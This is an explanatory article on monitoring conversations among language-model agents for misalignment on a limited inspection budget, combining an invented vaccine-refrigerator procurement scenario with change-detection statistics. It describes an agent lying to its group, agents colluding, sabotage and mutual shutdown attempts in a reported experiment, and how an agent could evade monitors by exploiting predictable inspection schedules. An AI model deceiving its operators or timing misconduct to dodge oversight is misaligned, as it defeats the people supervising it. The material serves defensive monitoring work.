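# Monitoring Conversations Among Language-Model Agents for Misalignment on a Limited Compute Budget

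## What a monitor of several agents watches, and what it can spend

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model gets a task, writes text, calls tools such as a web search or a payment system, reads the results and continues. In a multi-agent conversation, several agents exchange messages, and often call tools, while working on shared or competing tasks. Companies already use such groups to write software, analyse data and serve customers. A monitor is a program or model that watches the agents and can raise an alarm, block a step or call for review. According to Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents. An operator who cannot afford that has to choose what the monitor looks at.

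In an invented example, a chain of clinics assigns five agents to buy refrigerators for vaccines. A coordinator sets the tasks, a researcher looks up suppliers, a negotiator writes to the suppliers and reports their offers, a bookkeeper checks the budget, and a buyer places the order. They each speak once per round, in that order, for 20 rounds, which makes 100 messages. The negotiator reports the offers correctly for seven rounds, but in round 8, in message 38, it reports that the cheapest supplier has withdrawn, although the supplier's email contains no such statement. It repeats or defends the claim in every later round, so 13 of the 100 messages are misleading. The bookkeeper redoes the budget using the false information, and in round 15, in message 75, the buyer orders from a more expensive supplier. In real conversations, it is rarely this clear when trouble starts.

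### What counts as misaligned, and where it comes from

Misaligned behaviour is conduct that departs from what the system's operators intend, such as deception, unauthorised action or collusion. The negotiator's behaviour was misaligned because it misled the group, but the bookkeeper's wrong budget was only an honest mistake.

Researchers define misalignment differently, and their numbers depend on the definition. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) counts any gap between observed behaviour and what designers intended or users expected, including plain factual errors. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, measured departures from the published constitution on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent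 LLM Commerce*, judged 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, a proposal to collude, manipulation or a verifiably false claim, whatever the sender did afterwards, and found that 12.6 percent were misaligned. That figure includes false claims the sender may have believed, so the rate of deliberate deception is probably lower.

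The negotiator may have been a bad agent from the start, through faulty training or tampering, with no occasion to show it for seven rounds. Or it may have been sound until it read something, such as a supplier's email containing a prompt injection, which is text planted by an attacker to override the instructions of an agent that reads it. Messages from other agents can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high after a misaligned email, though they claim only an association. *The Shadow Self* (2026) classes malicious input and deliberate corruption of a model as misuse, and reserves "misalignment" for reliable agents that go wrong on benign input. That distinction is sensible for studying what a model values. It is less useful to the clinics, which overpay in either case, until someone has to decide whether to replace the model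 or filter its email.

Sometimes a group of agents causes harm even though no single agent is at fault. Suppose the coordinator asks for savings, the researcher lists maintenance as the largest cost, the negotiator obtains a contract without it, and the bookkeeper confirms the total. Each agent has done its narrow job, but the clinics end up with refrigerators that nobody services and vaccines that may spoil. Interaction-driven misalignment is misaligned behaviour that appears in the group but not when its agents are tested alone. Shen and colleagues compared the same models alone and in organisations on 12 tasks and concluded that "alignment does not compose by default".

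Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that groups of agents could acquire goals or capabilities that nobody can attribute to any one member. They sort group failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals clash) and collusion (agents cooperate although their operators want them to compete). Much miscoordination is just error, and operators want some of the conflict. Collusion is the hardest of the three for a monitor because it can arise even when every agent complies with its own rules, as the literature review in *Institutional AI* (2026) notes, and because it can look a lot like useful cooperation. In the vending simulation, two agents that pooled their orders to reach a supplier's minimum were cooperating legitimately, while two that agreed on retail prices were colluding.

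The phrase "emergent misalignment" is confusing here because it has two unrelated uses. In much of the literature, it means that fine-tuning a single model (training a finished model further) on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent for models with narrow medical, finance and sports training, each measured over 1,344 answers to prompts from outside the training subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the damage is broad but uneven across questions. A short test can therefore miss it.

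Li and colleagues use "emergent" differently, for conduct that arises among running agents although nobody set up the situation to provoke it. Their comparison with agents running alone covered only profits, so it doesn't show whether this conduct requires a group, or how many of the bad emails the same models would have written without rivals. It is clearest to call the effect in one model "emergent misalignment after narrow training" and the effect that disappears when the agents work alone "interaction-driven misalignment." A monitor may face both if a model with the narrow-training defect joins a group.

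### What a monitor may read and do

Message 38 is an unremarkable sentence about a supplier when read by itself. A monitor can establish that the sentence is false if it also has the record of tool calls, which includes the supplier's email. The negotiator's written reasoning, which many models produce before they answer, may reveal whether the negotiator misread the email or meant to mislead. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, would show whether somebody told it to favour the more expensive supplier.

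Li and colleagues analysed the emails in these layers. A language model labelled each email from its text. Ordinary code then compared the email's claims about identity, prices, balances, stock and past actions with the simulator's log, and another model call examined the reasoning that preceded the email. The researchers also searched the agents' instructions for any mention of deception or collusion and found none in the 52 of 58 archived files that were machine-readable. Even the log needed interpretation, because cash balances change during a simulated day and honest statements about them looked false. The researchers therefore left same-day balance claims out of the verdict.

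A monitor could also use internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its text. Zhang and colleagues found that activations recorded on a test prompt before narrow training could predict how aligned the model's answers would be afterward. This method forecasts the effect of training and does not yet detect misalignment in a running conversation. Reading activations also requires control of the model, which an operator who rents models from several companies does not have. That operator may not even have the logs. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) observe in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that the records of one task are often held by several parties who do not share them.

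A monitor that reads something suspicious can wait for more evidence, ask the agent for its source, flag the message, block it or call a human. Which of these it can do depends on where it sits in the system. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compares several positions. A proxy that all messages pass through can hold back a suspicious one, but the agents wait while it decides. A listener that receives copies of all traffic has the widest view and doesn't slow the agents down, but the recipient may have read a suspicious message by the time the listener flags it. In the paper's design, the monitor only detects problems, and a separate coordinating agent decides whether to quarantine the sender.

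### Before the action, during the run, afterwards

Checking actions before they run can catch harm just before it happens, which in the example is when the buyer places the order in round 15. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has such a check. According to InfoQ (2026), the system evaluates each proposed action before it runs, lets safe ones through and sends ambiguous ones to further checks. In a group, though, a harmful action may look fine. The buyer's order is within budget and comes from an honest agent, so only someone who knows what happened in round 8 would object.

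A monitor that runs during the conversation reads messages as they arrive. An alarm at message 38 would leave 36 messages to correct the record before the order goes out. A monitor that reviews the conversation afterwards has time to read everything. Its findings can lead to a cancelled order or a better model next time, but *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) objects that detection after an agent has acted cannot guarantee safety. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works after the fact, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that lower latency could eventually allow checks before actions.

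How much the timing matters depends on what damage the agents can do. Partnership on AI lists three factors: the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and what the agent's design lets it do. It recommends checks at several points because no single control catches every failure. The clinics can probably cancel an order for refrigerators, but they may not be able to recover deleted patient records.

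### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and detection delay

Suppose a monitor flags messages 12, 58, 61 and 73. Messages 58 and 73 are misleading messages from the negotiator, and the other two are harmless. The detection rate is the share of misaligned cases that the monitor flags, here 2 of 13 messages, or 15 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 2 of 87, or about 2 percent. Detection delay is the time or number of messages between the start of misaligned behaviour and the first correct alarm. Here the behaviour starts at message 38 and the alarm comes at message 58, so the delay is 20 messages, or four rounds.

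In message 61, the coordinator repeats the negotiator's claim in good faith, so flagging the message counts as a false alarm, even though a reviewer who investigated the flag would find the real problem.

The figures change if the unit is the conversation, so a rate means little without its unit. This monitor flagged the conversation, so it detected one case out of one. But its earliest flag, on message 12, came five rounds before anything was wrong, and a scoring rule that accepts any flag gives it credit for a false alarm. Longer conversations are also more likely to contain a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, independently of each other, will raise at least one false alarm in 63 percent of harmless conversations of 100 messages. In Gosmar and Dahl's test on 100 synthetic conversations, simple text-matching rules caught 46 percent of the bad conversations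 but only 11 percent of the bad messages. A check for suspicious patterns, such as bursts and repeated questions, caught 80 percent of the bad conversations but also flagged half of the harmless ones.

Average delay can also mislead, because it leaves out the cases that the monitor misses. A monitor that catches only blatant lies, but catches them at once, can have a very short average delay, so delay should be reported with the detection rate. The harm from a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

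### Four currencies

An inspection is a monitor's check of one message, action or stretch of conversation. The inspection budget limits what monitoring may use, measured in model calls, tokens (the word fragments providers usually bill by), added delay and human reviews. A per-message monitor judges each message or action by itself, while a conversation-level monitor judges messages from several agents together, with their history. The comparison below covers the simplest schemes, assuming that each message in the example has 150 tokens and leaving out the monitor's own instructions and answers.

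| What the monitor reads | Model calls | Tokens read | Earliest possible alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message by itself | 100 | 15,000 | after message 38 |
| Each message with everything before it | 100 | 757,500 | after message 38 |
| The whole history, once per round | 20 | 157,500 | after message 40 |
| The whole conversation, once at the end | 1 | 15,000 | after message 100 |

A monitor that reads the full history at every message uses fifty times as many tokens as one that reads each message alone. Reading the history once per round avoids most of that increase but adds a delay of two messages. Reading it once at the end uses as few tokens as the per-message monitor and far fewer calls, but it happens 25 messages after the order went out. The per-message monitor is quick and uses few tokens, but it is unlikely to catch message 38, which is suspicious only when read alongside the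 supplier's email.

Added delay is the time the agents spend waiting for the monitor. On a laptop, Gosmar and Dahl's rules took well under a millisecond per message, while the two local language models they tested averaged 9.5 and 5.6 seconds. If the agents had to wait for every verdict, the slower model would add about 16 minutes to the 100 messages. If the model runs as a listener, the agents don't wait, but the operator has to accept some detection delay. Faster hardware would shrink these figures. Gosmar and Dahl also cite a measurement in which cheaper models used more tokens and total cost did not fall, so switching to a cheaper model may not save money.

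Human review time runs out fastest. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per message, 1,000 harmless conversations a day produce about 1,000 false alarms, which take 83 hours to review at five minutes each. Overloaded reviewers also review less well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve every step stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that the company's automated check led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. This is a developer's finding about its own product, based on sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged and a model then graded. It is still a reason not to treat human review as the gold standard.

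An operator can usually save one resource by using more of another. Having a second model reread each alarm uses more calls and tokens but leaves less work for reviewers. A gate, a small first check that decides whether to run a larger monitor, saves compute on the traffic it passes. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a gate to cut the overhead of its classifiers for policy violations from 23 percent to about 1 percent. Those figures cover only compute and don't account for traffic that the gate wrongly passes, which the larger monitor never checks.

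Measuring how much such savings reduce reliability requires theory, experiments and observation of deployed systems. Theory can establish the minimum number of misses or the minimum delay for a given number of inspections, but only under assumptions that real agents may break. In experiments, researchers can check a monitor's verdicts against known facts. Li and colleagues did this with the simulator's log, and Gosmar and Dahl with attacks that a model wrote to order. However, simulated businesses and synthetic attacks may differ from what agents meet in practice. Deployed systems provide real traffic, but an operator can investigate every alarm and still not know how many cases passed without one. The result is a count of confirmed incidents and hardly ever a detection rate. Observation is still necessary because, as the US standards institute NIST puts it, AI systems have novel properties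 that show up in unpredictable ways.

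## What theory says about detection with few inspections

### Inspecting at random

The simplest way to save on inspections is to pick messages at random. Call a message bad if it is part of misaligned behaviour, and suppose that a monitor inspects each message with probability q and flags an inspected bad message with probability r. The monitor then catches any given bad message with probability qr. If the inspections and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of k bad messages is

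1 − (1 − qr)^k

and the first catch comes, on average, at bad message number 1/(qr).

A monitor that inspects a fifth of all messages (q = 0.2) and recognises four out of five of the bad ones it reads (r = 0.8) has a 58 percent chance of catching at least one bad message in the first five and an 82.5 percent chance in the first ten. The average wait for a catch is 6.25 bad messages. In the clinics' conversation, the negotiator sends eight misleading messages before the buyer places the order, so this monitor has a 75 percent chance of raising an alarm in time.

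Detection depends only on the product of q and r. A monitor with half the r that reads twice as many messages detects equally well, but it raises more false alarms because it inspects more harmless messages. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless messages it inspects. At q = 0.2, it flags a harmless conversation of 100 messages with probability 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.02)^100, or 33 percent. Inspecting every message would catch the negotiator almost at once, but it would raise that probability to 87 percent.

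### Why most alarms are false

Misaligned behaviour is probably rare in most systems, so most alarms can be false even when a monitor flags few harmless conversations. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations are bad, and that a monitor flags 80 percent of the bad conversations and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms are real, or about 14 percent.

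In general, if a share p of conversations is bad, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Even catching every bad conversation would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 14 to 17 percent. To make half the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.8 percent. The random inspector described above does much worse, because it flags a third of all harmless conversations. Even if it caught 90 of the 100 bad ones, fewer than 3 percent of its alarms would be real.

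The random inspector has so many false alarms because it raises an alarm after a single flag. Waiting for a second flag would be better if that added little delay.

### Adding up weak evidence

Statisticians have worked on this problem since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly for factories. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces it to Walter Shewhart's control charts, which raised an alarm as soon as one measurement fell outside set limits. A per-message monitor works the same way. It is easy to build but slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest measurement.

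In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test that adds up evidence until there is enough to decide between two hypotheses, in this case that an agent is misaligned or that it is harmless. The test compares how likely each observation is under the two hypotheses. The monitor in the example flags 80 percent of bad messages and 2 percent of harmless ones, so a flag is 40 times as likely if the agent is misaligned, and an inspection without a flag is about 0.2 times as likely. The test adds the natural logarithm of each ratio to the agent's score, so a flag adds 3.69 and an inspection without a flag subtracts 1.59.

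Wald's test stops when the score crosses an upper or a lower limit, and the tolerated error rates determine both limits. If the operator accepts a 1 percent chance of accusing a harmless agent and a 5 percent chance of clearing a misaligned one, the limits are about ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55 and ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99. Two flags in a row are then enough to accuse the agent, and two inspections without a flag are enough to clear it. Under Wald's assumptions, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

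However, Wald's test assumes the agent is either misaligned from the start or not at all. It would almost certainly clear the negotiator after round 2, six rounds before the lie. Continuing to update the score would not help, because after seven rounds without a flag the score would be −11.1, and three flags in a row would only bring it back to about zero.

E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which never lets the score fall below zero. If W is the score before an inspection and x is the evidence from the new message, the new score is

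max(0, W + x)

and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold b. A long record of good behaviour therefore gives an agent no credit that it could use up later. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain, the score drifts down while nothing is wrong and climbs after the change.

According to Halme and Koivunen, a threshold of b = ln γ is enough to keep an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. For γ = 1,000, the threshold is 6.91. If the monitor keeps a separate score for each agent and reads every message, the negotiator's score stays at zero for seven rounds. The score rises to 3.69 if the monitor flags message 38, and to 7.38 if it also flags message 43, which triggers the alarm. If the monitor misses message 43, the score falls to 2.10, and two more flags in a row trigger the alarm at message 53.

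With these numbers, the monitor raises the alarm after about 2.8 bad messages on average, compared with 1.25 if a single flag is enough. The average gap between false alarms grows from 50 harmless messages to about 2,500, and the monitor flags about four out of 100 harmless conversations rather than 87. An operator would nearly always accept slower detection for this reduction in false alarms, unless a single message can do serious damage.

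### The limit on delay

Lorden asked in 1971 how quick any such rule could be. For each rule, he took the average delay in the worst case, meaning the worst moment for the change and the worst possible sequence of messages before it. For rules with at least γ observations between false alarms, the worst-case delay cannot be much smaller than

ln γ / I

where I is the average evidence in one bad message. (Statisticians call I the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change.) The limit becomes exact as γ grows. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches it in that sense, and Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is the best possible rule for any γ by Lorden's measure, if the observations are independent and both distributions are known.

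For the monitor in the example, I is 0.8 × 3.69 − 0.2 × 1.59 = 2.63, so the limit for γ = 1,000 is about 2.6 bad messages. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than one bad message to the delay.

That changes if the monitor is weak. A monitor that flags half of the bad messages and a tenth of the harmless ones gets only 0.51 units of evidence from a bad message. For the same γ it needs about 13.5 bad messages, and the negotiator sends only 13 in the whole conversation. Even if the clinics could run this monitor on every message, it would be of little use as their only protection, because there are no more messages to read. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a more extreme example, in which the average of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation. The change is invisible to the eye, and a good algorithm detects it about 500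 observations later.

CUSUM doesn't require an estimate of how often agents go wrong. An operator who has a rough estimate can use a related method by Shiryaev, which computes the probability that an agent has already gone wrong and raises an alarm when this probability is high enough. Suppose 1 percent of conversations contain one misaligned agent, which is equally likely to be any of the five and to go wrong at any of its 20 messages. After a run of harmless-looking messages, two flags in a row raise the probability that the agent has gone wrong to only 17 percent, and a third raises it to 89 percent. An alarm after two flags may still be right if a human can check it quickly, but it would be too early to shut the agent down.

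### Skipping messages

The analysis so far assumes that the monitor reads every message. If it reads a random fifth of them and keeps a CUSUM score, it needs about 14 bad messages on average to raise the alarm, one more than the negotiator sends. Detection is slow because what the monitor has already read doesn't affect which messages it reads next. After a flag, the negotiator's next message is by far the most useful one to inspect, but the monitor skips it four times out of five.

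*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) adds a limit on the share of observations that the monitor may use before the change. The measure of delay accounts for observations after the change. The paper's algorithm, DE-CuSum, lets the score fall below zero. While the score is negative, the monitor skips messages, and each skipped message raises the score by a fixed amount μ. The monitor inspects again when the score returns to zero.

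With μ = 0.4 in the clinics' case, an inspection without a flag lowers an agent's score from 0 to −1.59, and the monitor skips that agent's next four messages. After a flag, the score is positive, so the monitor reads the agent's next message. It reads the negotiator's messages in rounds 1, 6 and 11. If it flags the message in round 11, it also reads the one in round 12, and a second flag raises the alarm at message 58, which is 17 messages before the order.

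The comparison below assumes that a lie can begin at any point in the cycle. The delay is the number of bad messages from one agent, including the one that triggers the alarm.

| How the monitor works | Share of harmless messages inspected | Bad messages until the alarm, on average | Harmless messages between false alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, alarm at first flag | 100% | 1.25 | 50 |
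| Reads everything, CUSUM | 100% | 2.8 | 2,500 |
| Reads at random, alarm at first flag | 20% | 6.25 | 250 |
| Reads at random, CUSUM | 20% | 14 | 12,500 |
| Skips after a harmless result, DE-CuSum | about 20% | 6 | 12,000 |

DE-CuSum detects a change about as fast as random inspection that raises an alarm at the first flag, and its false alarms are almost 50 times rarer. Banerjee and Veeravalli found in simulations with a continuous signal that reading half of the observations added little delay, while reading a quarter added about six time steps. They also proved that the added delay stays below a fixed bound, however rare the operator wants false alarms to be. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the version using Shiryaev's probabilities kept the delay within 10 percent of the original while cutting observations before the change by more than half.

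In these papers, "asymptotically optimal" means that the algorithm's delay, divided by the best possible delay, approaches one as false alarms become extremely rare. Such an algorithm can still be six steps slower than the best possible, which does not matter if the best possible delay is 1,000 steps but matters a lot in a conversation that lasts 20 rounds. An operator should also measure the share of messages inspected. Banerjee and Veeravalli's approximation for this share is good when the share is small, but in one of their tests it gave 68 percent when the real figure was 58.

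### Five agents and one inspection per round

DE-CuSum can use more inspections than planned when several agents look suspicious at the same time. Suppose the clinics' monitor can never inspect more than one of the five agents per round.

For this case, Halme and Koivunen describe a rule that Dragalin proposed. The monitor stays with one agent until its CUSUM score either reaches the threshold, which raises an alarm, or falls to zero, which sends the monitor to the next agent. Xu, Mei and Moustakides studied this kind of rotation in *Optimum multi-stream sequential change-point detection with sampling control* (2021). Halme and Koivunen report that the paper proves the rotation's worst-case delay stays within a constant of the best possible, even if the agents differ in how they normally behave. When only one agent changes, this holds even in comparison with rules that may read everything.

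In the clinics' conversation, the monitor would inspect the coordinator in round 1, the researcher in round 2 and the negotiator in round 3. If it raised no false flags, it would return to the negotiator in round 8, when the lie begins. It would flag message 38, stay with the negotiator and raise an alarm at message 43 if it flagged that as well. This timing is lucky, because if the lie had begun one round later, the monitor would not have returned to the negotiator until round 13, and the alarm would have come at message 68 at the earliest. That is still before the order, but with 50 agents the monitor could take 49 rounds to come back. The constant in the proof includes this search time.

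A false flag also does more harm under this rule. After one false flag, the score needs three inspections without a flag to return to zero, so the monitor doesn't inspect the other four agents for three rounds.

If the budget covers several agents per round, the monitor can keep a score for each agent and watch those with the highest scores. Halme and Koivunen note that the monitor may then get stuck watching the same few agents. Raising the score of every unwatched agent slightly at each step can help. In experiments, small increases worked better than none, though nobody has a simple way to find the best size. An operator could also favour agents whose messages reach many others.

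The right way to combine the scores depends on how many agents have gone wrong. The obvious method is to raise an alarm when any one score crosses the threshold, which suits a single lying negotiator. *Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection In Multistream Data* (2018) notes that this method performs poorly when many streams change. Mei's alternative adds up all the scores, so it can detect five agents that each look slightly wrong, but the scores of the harmless agents add noise when only one is bad. In simulations of 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen found that methods designed for a few affected streams were fastest when one stream changed but lost their advantage when many did.

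Collusion can be even harder to detect, because each agent's messages may look normal while only the relation between them changes. For example, two agents that agree on retail prices might each set a plausible price every day. A monitor that reads one agent at a time and keeps no record of the other can't detect that the prices move together, so it would have to inspect pairs. Five agents form ten pairs. With a budget of one pair per round, a full rotation takes ten rounds, which is half the conversation. Halme and Koivunen report that, under certain conditions, rotation can remain close to optimal for changes of this kind among rules with the same inspection limit.

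### A gate before a costly monitor

A gate decides what to inspect in a different way, by looking briefly at everything. Let the gate cost c per message and the full monitor m. The gate sends a bad message to the monitor with probability g and a harmless one with probability h. If a share p of all messages is bad, the average cost per message is

c + m × (pg + (1 − p)h)

The monitor checks only the messages the gate sends on. If it flags a share r of the bad messages and a share f of the harmless messages that reach it, the whole system has a detection rate of g × r and a false-alarm rate of h × f.

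Suppose 1 percent of messages are bad and the gate uses a twentieth as much compute per message as the full monitor. The gate passes 90 percent of the bad messages and 10 percent of the harmless ones to the monitor, which again has r = 0.8 and f = 0.02. The system then uses about 16 percent as much compute as full monitoring and catches 72 percent of bad messages, while full monitoring catches 80 percent. Random inspection with the same compute would catch less than 13 percent.

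Most of the compute goes to harmless messages, which account for 9.9 points of the 15.8 percent. The gate itself accounts for 5 points and bad messages for 0.9. When misaligned behaviour is rare, the best way to save compute is therefore usually to have the gate send on fewer harmless messages. The gate must do this without lowering g, because the detection rate cannot exceed g, however good the monitor is.

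With the same compute, a gate beats random inspection when g is larger than the system's compute as a share of full monitoring. Here g is 0.90 and the share is 0.16. A gate that passed bad and harmless messages equally often would be worse than random inspection, because the operator would spend compute on it and learn nothing. The formula assumes that r stays the same after the gate. But the bad messages that pass the gate may be the blatant ones, which the monitor would have caught anyway, so the operator has to measure r on gated traffic.

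### A random sample of what the gate lets through

To estimate how many bad messages a gate lets through, the operator can also send a random 5 percent of the remaining traffic to the full monitor.

If 1,000 of 100,000 daily messages are bad, the gate in the example does not send 100 bad messages and 89,100 harmless ones to the monitor. A 5 percent sample of these unsent messages contains about five bad ones, and the monitor catches four. This raises the detection rate from 72 to 72.4 percent and the cost of monitoring by 28 percent, so the sample is not worth the money as a way of catching misaligned behaviour.

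The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many bad messages the gate misses, which the operator cannot learn from flagged traffic alone. If a monitor that recognises 80 percent of bad messages catches four in a 5 percent sample, the gate missed an estimated 4/(0.05 × 0.8) = 100. The gate sent on about 900 bad messages, so g is about 900/1,000, or 90 percent.

One day is too short for a good estimate. If the misses are independent, four catches are compatible with about 30 to 250 missed messages. After a month at the same rate, the range narrows to roughly 80 to 120 per day. The true uncertainty is larger because bad messages tend to come in groups from the same conversation. Even a day with no catches is compatible with about 75 missed messages.

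The monitor's false alarms are a bigger problem. Besides the four bad messages, it flags about 89 harmless ones in the sample, so the total number of flags would make the gate look terrible. A person has to check all 93, which takes almost eight hours at five minutes each. Checking only flagged messages also can't find bad ones that both the gate and the monitor miss. To find those, people would have to read part of the sample, including messages the monitor didn't flag.

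### What happens when the assumptions fail

The monitor's errors probably aren't independent, although the calculations so far treat them as if they were. The negotiator keeps repeating the same lie, and a monitor that can't see the supplier's email may miss it every time. Suppose r = 0.8 means the monitor always recognises four out of five kinds of lie and never recognises the fifth. Inspecting a random 20 percent of messages then has a 71 percent chance of catching a lie within ten bad messages, compared with 82.5 percent if its errors were independent. The chance never exceeds 80 percent, however long the conversation lasts.

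A second monitor is also less useful when it repeats the first one's errors. In the example where 14 percent of alarms were real, a second monitor with the same error rates could reread every alarm. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, 72 percent of the alarms it confirmed would be real, though the detection rate would fall from 80 to 64 percent. If it wrongly confirmed half of the first monitor's false alarms, only 21 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real. Two copies of one language model with similar instructions are likely to be closer to this second case. A different model, or ordinary code that checks the tool log, should add more evidence than another reading by the same model.

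CUSUM is particularly sensitive to repeated false flags. Suppose the monitor flags a harmless agent's odd phrase, and the agent's next message has a 50 percent chance of another false flag for the same reason. The average gap between false alarms then shrinks from about 2,500 messages to about 100.

Veeravalli and Banerjee describe how Lai extended CUSUM to messages that depend on each other, by counting only the evidence each message adds given everything before it. The rule for setting the threshold still holds, and so does a version of Lorden's limit under some further conditions. But the monitor must know how likely each message is given the whole history, both if the agents are harmless and if they are misaligned. Nobody has such a model of agent conversations. A language model that reads the history could approximate it, but it would use far more tokens per inspection, so the operator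 could run fewer inspections.

The theory also assumes that the operator knows what misaligned messages look like. Operators usually have plenty of harmless traffic but few examples of the behaviour they fear. Statisticians deal with this by estimating the change from the data while looking for it, or by averaging over many possible changes. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that both methods can be as fast as CUSUM with full knowledge when false alarms are extremely rare. At realistic false-alarm rates, not knowing the change adds more delay. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit on the delay for a broad class of models, in which an unknown change with K separate features adds (K/2) ln ln γ to the ln γ in Lorden's limit. For γ = 1,000 and ten unknown features, this adds 9.7 to the original 6.9, so the delay would more than double. The formula is exact only for large γ, but it shows why a monitor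 that looks for one specific kind of misconduct can be much faster than one that looks for anything unusual.

Limited inspections make this harder, because the monitor must learn what the change looks like while searching for the agent that has changed. In *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026) study the case where one stream's average shifts by an unknown amount and the monitor can watch only one stream at a time. Their algorithm mostly follows the most suspicious stream and sometimes switches at random, less often as time passes. They prove that its detection delay comes close to a common benchmark for the best possible delay, without assuming a minimum size for the shift. The algorithm still needs a numerical signal whose average shifts, and a monitor's verdicts on messages may not provide one.

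Most of these methods also assume that a change lasts. If the negotiator lied once and then went back to honest work, a rule that needs two flags would probably never raise an alarm, and random inspection would have only a 16 percent chance of catching the lie. Halme and Koivunen mention newer methods that maximise the chance of detection within a short period, but those can't catch a lie in a message that nobody read. Irreversible actions, such as deleting records, therefore need an inspection every time, whatever the budget for ordinary messages.

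Finally, agents may know that they are being monitored, unlike factory machines. Lorden's worst case covers part of this problem. Veeravalli and Banerjee, citing Moustakides, explain that it corresponds to an opponent who sees every observation and picks the worst moment for the change. That opponent chooses only the timing, but a misaligned agent could also word its messages to look harmless, which reduces the evidence in each one and lengthens the detection delay even for the best rule.

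A predictable schedule is easier to exploit. An agent that knew the monitor reads its messages in rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16 could lie in the other 16 rounds without any risk. The operator can prevent this by choosing at random when to inspect an agent and reading its messages continuously only after a flag. In the clinics' example, detection then takes about eight bad messages on average, compared with six for the fixed schedule and 14 for purely random reading with CUSUM. Two extra bad messages seem acceptable in exchange for a schedule that agents can't predict. Random timing helps only if agents can't tell when the monitor is reading, and an agent may notice if it has to wait for a verdict.

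## Experiments on how misaligned behaviour arises between agents

Only experiments can show how much evidence a bad message contains. In most of them, researchers instruct one agent to misbehave, or tell two agents to collude, and record what happens.

Conflict is probably the easiest to notice of the three kinds of group failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared one codebase but had slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. This behaviour would show up quickly in a log of their commands, but collusion and the quiet spread of bad behaviour are harder to detect.

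### A defect from narrow training

Betley and colleagues, who named emergent misalignment, found it in models trained on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives an example from the training data in which a user asks for a web form for entering a short biography and receives code with a security hole. In a control dataset, which the paper classes as aligned, the user asks for vulnerable code to test a security scanner, and the code is openly labelled as vulnerable.

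Testing such a model before it joins a group may not reveal the defect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models trained on insecure code with a system prompt that called them malicious and evil, a method that reduces misalignment in standard tests. The models still misbehaved when a system prompt mentioned insecure code, and also under harmless prompts unlike the one used in training. The same prompts did not make the original model, or one trained on secure code, misbehave. In a group, an agent reads instructions and messages that no earlier test included, and any of them might trigger misbehaviour.

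In these experiments, each model answered questions alone, so the rates may not carry over to a group of agents working together. If they did, the misbehaviour would be intermittent. If one of the clinics' agents were the model with narrow medical training mentioned earlier, and 27 percent of its messages were bad, as in its tests, its first five messages would have a 79 percent chance of including at least one bad one. A blatant one could be enough for a human to act on.

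An alarm based on accumulated evidence would take much longer. The monitor from the CUSUM example would flag about 23 percent of this agent's messages. If the CUSUM score were tuned to an agent whose every message is bad, it would fall more between flags than it rose with them. Even with the right tuning, Lorden's limit on detection delay is about 18 messages at one false alarm per 1,000 messages, and each agent sends only 20.

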